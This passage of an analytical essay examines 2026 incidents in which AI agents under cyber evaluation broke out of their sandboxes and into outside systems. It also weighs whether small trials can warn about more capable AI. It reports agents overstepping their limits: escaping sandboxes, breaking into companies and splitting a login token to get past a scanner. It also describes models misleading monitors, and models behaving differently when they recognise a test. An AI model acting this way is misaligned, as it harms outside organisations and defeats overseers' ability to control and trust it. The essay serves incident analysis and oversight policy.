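| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | Security alert, then an investigation |
| Anthropic, at Irregular | One case in January, others from April | July 24 for three cases; August or later for the fourth | Searches of old records |
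| Google, at Irregular | May | Irregular told affected laboratories in late July | Notice from the tester |
| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | Alert about unusual network traffic |

Monitoring a cyber evaluation is hard because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular says that existing tools also flag most permitted attacks, and that the incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on its incidents, those that reviewed the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept insisting that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor too. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught such behaviour reliably. A monitor should therefore compare the agent's actions and network traffic with the agreed scope, whatever reasons the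 agent gives.

**Authority to stop.** AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert. At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs in May and a different team handled the crash in July. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Those who want to restart a test should bear the same burden of proof, since OpenAI resumed its tests in July before anyone in charge understood what had gone wrong.

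**Prompt notice.** An organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or warn its customers. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and began notifying those affected on July 27. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Google's break-ins happened in May, but the tester didn't tell the laboratories until late July, and the public learned of them from the press in September. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Google's assurance that the three companies were made aware, but gives no date. Organisers should have to warn those affected within a fixed time, such as 24 hours after finding evidence of a break-in, even if they can't yet explain it. This duty should apply even if the model stopped itself and the organisers think no harm was done, because the model was still inside somebody's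 system.

**Liability.** Anthropic says it is making repairs as if it alone were responsible, although it and Irregular both missed the fault. By the same principle, a company whose database an agent has copied should be able to claim compensation from the laboratory without first working out who misconfigured what. The laboratory can then recover the tester's share under their contract. The laboratory and tester should agree on these terms and on insurance before the trial, as with the pilots discussed in the last section.

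### Realism against containment

Agents may need internet access during a trial because attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because a test without it is less like a real attack and may miss a danger that the model will pose after release. A test cut off from the internet can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test.

Containing a trial protects outsiders but can limit what the trial shows about real-world behavior. Anthropic recreated its worst incident, which involved Mythos 5, in a simulation that put no outsider at risk. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

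The organisations differ mainly in how readily they would open the connection.

| Organisation | Position on internet access during cyber evaluations |
|---|---|
| Irregular | Sometimes critical; the field needs shared standards for controlling it |
| AISI | Allowed when testers can justify it, with detailed limits on where the agent can go |
| Anthropic | None by default; exceptions depend on whether testers can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope |
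| OpenAI | Stronger isolation for risky work, with monitoring of the model's reasoning |

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would act so recklessly, which supports AISI's description of the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover. But the test may not have needed real victims. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. If it had added one to its tests earlier, as it has since done, it might have found the problem without anything being uploaded to a public library.

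As with aerocapture, organisers can ask which feature of the real environment the risk depends on. To test whether an agent can use published information in an attack, they can give it a stored copy of the relevant pages. To test whether it will deceive a person, they can have volunteers play the maintainer of a software project. They need a live connection only for questions that no such substitute can answer, and they can limit it to a short list of approved sites. Even a narrow connection carries some risk, since OpenAI's agents got out through a service meant only to supply them with software.

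When testers cannot answer a question without exposing strangers to attack, they should report it as unanswered. The laboratory can then assume the worst about the ability in question when it chooses safeguards. This may delay a useful product, but that burden falls on the laboratory rather than on the strangers the test would have put at risk.

### What has changed since

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July and has restarted them with a monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its new conditions. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. It applies its strictest security to work on Astra and to all other cyber work. It has kept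 many projects paused until they can move to the more secure systems, and is moving safety research first.

AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and is checking past evaluations for incidents it may have missed. This check matters because Anthropic's first search missed a January break-in, which came to light only when staff were assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Irregular has set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment and plans to publish proposed standards.

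These are mostly promises by the organisations whose tests went wrong, so it matters who can check them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and saw more than a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning signs in May. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for eight weeks or longer, with access to records from outside the incident period and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

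METR wants independent investigations to look for root causes, including whether training rewarded the behaviour, and to assess whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests doing narrower ones first to establish basic facts. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, and wanted laws requiring companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents. The NTSB's inquiry into the 787 battery, which blamed the regulator as well as Boeing, shows why such independence is useful.

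New legal limits on AI looked unlikely in the United States in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. But President Trump had rejected limits, saying he was more worried about losing the country's lead over China. A government that does not want to restrict AI could still require the organisers of a trial to notify anyone the trial harms and submit to an independent investigation, since neither duty stops anyone from building a model.

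## Whether small trials can warn about more capable AI

People stopped the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and the organisations affected could repair the damage. Some researchers expect future AI systems that could prevent people from stopping them or repairing the damage they cause. They argue that no trial can show beforehand how such a system would behave, because a trial is safe only if the system cannot do irreversible harm during it.

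### Why the first dangerous case cannot be rehearsed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development into the time before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone and the time after. Developers can safely test their methods only in the first period, but they have to work in the second. The argument has five premises, and a reader can accept some without the rest.

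1. People will build AI systems that could kill everyone, or resist correction, if they tried.
2. A serious failure at that point would be permanent, so nobody could fix the design and try again.
3. In any safe test the AI has no real chance to take over, and if it reasons correctly it knows this.
4. The step from test to reality is large enough to change how the AI behaves. It will be more capable and have new options, and it may have designed its own successor.
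5. Nobody understands AI well enough to predict that change.

If all five are true, the first system able to do irreversible harm will also be the first real test of the methods meant to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers should stop trying to make AI as capable as possible.

The third premise is close to true by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a safe test to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted to rule the country. He would know the townspeople could still throw him out. Developers could instead trick an AI into believing it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to fall for this is not the one to worry about, and that hearing about a weapon differs from having built one.

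Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, denies ever having claimed that developers must work everything out from pure theory, so his argument leaves room for learning from experiments. One reader replied that the question is whether developers can learn enough before the critical moment. Another objected that the essay gives no way to work out how much of what developers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to people who are confident that a lot carries over.

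### Three replies

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that AI could permanently disempower humanity and that alignment (making AI systems try to do what people want) has to work on the first critical try. He disagrees about how much people can learn before then. Developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable, so he sees no single great leap from weak AI to strong. He thinks they can also study particular failures early, including an AI that behaves well only to deceive them. He also expects AI to speed up safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

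Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. A trial could reveal the problem and nobody would have to act. His concession is a reason for regulators to require trials that look for deception and loss of control, because companies have too little commercial reason to run them.

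OpenAI replies that developers should release AI in stages and learn from each release, which it calls iterative deployment. Its March 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two views of progress. In the first, AI becomes powerful in one sudden leap, and developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. In the second, AI advances through a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second. It also conceded part of the fourth premise by warning that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

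OpenAI cited its initial decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of the first view. Its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, disputed this history. According to Fortune (2025), he said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which is iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can be very cautious about a release and still learn from it.

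In July 2026, the company argued more narrowly in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should follow testing with limited, monitored use and keep the ability to pause or withdraw the model. This is good advice whether progress is smooth or sudden, but it depends on people still being able to pause the model. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the case in which people can't pause it.

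The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society over decades and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that the long route from a new capability to its effects gives society many chances to intervene.

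They use slow adoption mainly to argue about the economy. On safety, they argue that people can control AI systems from outside without first aligning them, and that this does not look especially hard. Against misuse, they want society to invest in resilience, with many separate defences, because keeping AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single barrier (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*). The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that control is enough.

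The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the idea that harm occurs only after deployment, because the agents were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the remedy was better external control, which they recommend. But the existing controls failed at a leading laboratory, which suggests that external control is harder to achieve than they expected.

### Whether failures appear first in mild form

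OpenAI's July 2026 article supports Christiano's view that weaker systems give warning. It describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI's staff had been trying out. They asked it to improve on a public record for training a small language model and to post the result only on Slack. The public contest's instructions called for a submission to GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then made the submission. In another task, a scanner blocked the model when it tried to use a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, and it wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

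OpenAI paused the model, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before running. Grading failures by the damage done will underrate such behaviour, which could be much more serious on another machine or if the command did run.

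Small failures came before the Hugging Face attack, but the people at OpenAI who could have used the warning did not. OpenAI published the article on July 20, just as it was discovering that other agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had restored access to the long-running model several weeks earlier, so it had watched one model escape from a sandbox before the attack began. Yet it ran its cyber evaluations, where an escape was likely to do more harm, without its monitor for written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that the earlier warnings, in May and July, had involved the same service that the attackers later broke through.

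Outsiders drew different lessons from the attack.

- Hugging Face's chief executive called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents and wanted the details released for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).
- Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models to defend itself, because their makers had limited the models' cyber abilities, and it had to use Chinese ones. Nvidia then formed an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share defensive tools, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports.
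- The security company Recorded Future considered OpenAI's account of the danger inflated, and blamed poor governance in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

These lessons are all about present-day AI. The attack provides much less evidence about the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because nobody knows what the agents would have done with a real chance to take permanent control. People can only study failures they survived, so both sides would expect a long record of mild failures.

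### Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Unlike a heat shield, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% within one experimental training run.

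If a model recognises a test in 20.6% of runs and always behaves well when it does, only 794 of a thousand clean runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise the test. If recognition is random, the loss is small. By the rule of three, the highest plausible rate of bad behaviour in unrecognised situations rises from 0.30% to 0.38%. But a model is probably more likely to become suspicious when a test gives it an unusual opportunity to do harm, and those tests matter most here. Researchers also can't count recognition that a model doesn't reveal.

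If a model hides its intentions whenever it suspects a test, running more of the same tests barely helps. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model would take a real opportunity to do serious harm. A pass lowers that chance to 2.2% if the trial would expose such a model 80% of the time, but only to 9.1% if the trial would expose it 10% of the time.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. This may have happened when Anthropic's newer models misbehaved in a simulation they had recognised as one. The third premise assumes that an AI knows whether it is being tested, but Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated. An AI that mistakes reality for a test can do great harm without planning to deceive anyone, though a more convincing test has a fair chance of exposing that fault.

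Good behaviour taught in one setting carries over only partly to others. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned elsewhere. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations. OpenAI therefore had no principled way to predict which limits would hold.

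Laboratories have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to check whether it behaves well for the right reasons. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other software, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. The best method for comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in use is therefore becoming less reliable as models become more capable.

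### Whether capability grows in small steps

People who say that AI progress is gradual can mean different things. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes OpenAI for never making clear what it meant by "continuous". Yudkowsky argues that gradual change does not protect people if it happens faster than they can respond. In 1940 the German army entered France one battalion at a time, through a forest that the French had expected to slow it down. The French could watch it happening, but they had no time to rebuild their defences.

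Steady improvement in a skill can also suddenly change which tasks a model can finish. Suppose an attack needs 100 steps in a row to succeed.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

If testers record only completed attacks, they would see one model almost always fail and another, one or two versions later, usually succeed. Tracking intermediate steps, as the biology trial did, would give them earlier warning, but only if they know what the steps are. A model that finds a different route could complete the attack without completing any of the steps they track.

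OpenAI's long-running model is an example of this. Earlier models stopped and reported back when the sandbox blocked them, but the new one kept trying for an hour and got out. Persistence may have increased gradually from model to model, even though the outcome changed abruptly.

Model size is also a poor guide to which models need new trials. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to an unreleased research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released. A rule requiring new trials only for larger models could have exempted the research model.

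Pachocki expects AI systems over the next few years to make jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, and to do a growing share of their own development. He bases this partly on unpublished internal results that outsiders can't check, and he works for a company that gains from such expectations. Still, his forecast is in some tension with OpenAI's 2025 position that each system prepares people for the next. People have time to learn from each jump only if the gaps between jumps are long enough, and Pachocki himself wants developers to slow down for this reason.

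### How far the comparison with space probes holds

Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to launching a space probe that nobody can reach afterwards. One of the two cases in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is NASA's $813 million Mars Observer, which went silent three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours seeped through a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not have reproduced 11 months of leakage in weightlessness.

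The other case is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had built so that engineers could repair it by sending new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no more corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

The comparison holds in both respects. An AI able to take control would be in conditions that no test had reproduced. Similarly, the 2023 NASA team found that an Earth flight could not test the main risks of aerocapture at Uranus. The means of correcting an AI are also part of the system that can fail. For example, Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning also misled monitors that reviewed it.

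One reply to Yudkowsky restates the problem: a project fails when it drifts off course faster than people can notice and correct it. Nobody noticed the vapour on Mars Observer, and a bad update left people unable to correct Viking 1. This version is more useful to a regulator than the idea of having "one shot", because a trial can measure how fast a project drifts and how fast people notice and correct it.

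Two other differences make AI harder to assess with small trials. An AI model might conceal a flaw from its testers, which a leaking valve cannot do. Engineers also know the physical laws governing how heat and stress change with speed and size, so they can use a scale model to predict how a large craft will behave and can tell roughly where the prediction stops being reliable. AI developers have seen performance improve consistently with computing power, but they can infer little from that trend about what a model will do when it has a chance to break the rules.

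In another way, AI is easier to study than a spacecraft. NASA had one Mars Observer and could not rerun its mission to see what went wrong. Developers can copy a model, return it to a recorded moment and change one detail of its situation, as Anthropic did when it reran Mythos 5. They can do this thousands of times, with many models of intermediate ability.

Having only one try also doesn't by itself determine the odds of success. The Curiosity rover landed precisely on Mars on its first try. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that Germany, too, had only one try at invading France in 1940, and succeeded. Yudkowsky answers that probes succeed because engineers attempt only what should work according to well-understood physics. So the comparison supports the second premise, that a failure could be permanent, but the reasons to expect failure have to come from the fourth and fifth premises.

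### What a trial can still establish

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a trial of today's AI could not certify that a much more capable system is safe, but a bad result would still be a useful warning. A developer whose current model escapes its restrictions has reason to stop before building a stronger one, even without knowing how the stronger one would behave.

A trial can also test the people and equipment around the model. Organisers can find out whether a sandbox holds against today's agents, how long staff take to notice a breach, and whether the person with authority to stop the run does so. They can plant a violation and time the response rather than wait for a model to misbehave. Passing such a drill would not prove that the same team could contain a superintelligence, but failing would show that it is not ready to contain even much weaker systems.

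Trials can also test a developer's predictions. Before training its next model, a developer could write down how often it expects the model to exceed its permissions in a specified trial. If the forecast is badly wrong for a modestly more capable model, nobody should trust the developer's forecast for a much more capable one. Several good forecasts in a row would justify some confidence in the next forecast, provided the gain in ability is similar.

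A long run of successes can still end abruptly. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Newton's physics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. The early signs were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The two imagine a regulator who has to refuse a flight at such speeds because of that discrepancy, despite many successful tests, and they doubt that a real regulator would do so. Regulators would be more likely to act on such signs if developers had to report every behaviour they could not explain, including harmless ones, and what they had done to explain it.

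### What would have to replace the missing trial

The most direct substitute for trials would be a theory of how an AI's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory would let developers reproduce in a laboratory the state of mind of an AI with a real chance to take over. Pachocki thinks such a theory is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, developers would need to build more powerful AI before they could tell whether it is safe. Christiano hopes that AI will become useful for safety research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, which would avoid this problem, but nobody can confirm that order in advance.

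Researchers could also look inside the model instead of relying on what it does or writes. This could reveal an intention that the model never acts on in a test. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about this work, and Pachocki wants monitors with direct access to a model's internal workings. But researchers have to calibrate these tools on models that are safe to study, so they would still be assuming that the tools also work on stronger ones.

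Narayanan and Kapoor's outside controls don't require predicting a model's goals. A model that cannot reach a power station's computers cannot attack them, whatever its goals. But the controls have to withstand abilities they haven't been tested against, and in July 2026 agents got past one by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

Pachocki wants developers to write safety cases, arguments backed by evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. He wants governments, international bodies or outside auditors to enforce shared safety standards as a condition of further development. A safety case should list what no trial has tested, as NASA's engineers are supposed to do with their list of exceptions, and explain why the system is believed to be safe anyway. Good behavior in a trial would not be a sufficient reason for an AI that might be able to escape human control.

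If a developer has no better reason, the alternative is to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole field to back off. Pachocki would continue, but he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist.
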